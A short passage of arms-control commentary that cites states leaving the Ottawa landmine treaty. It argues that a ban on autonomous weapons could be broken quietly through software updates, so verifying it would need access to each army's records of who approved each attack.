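States can also abandon a ban when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa treaty because they fear a Russian attack. They had to give six months' notice, so their neighbours and their own voters knew in advance. A member of a treaty on autonomous weapons could break it less visibly, with a software update. To detect this, inspectors would probably need records of who approved each attack, and an army would have to let foreigners read them.
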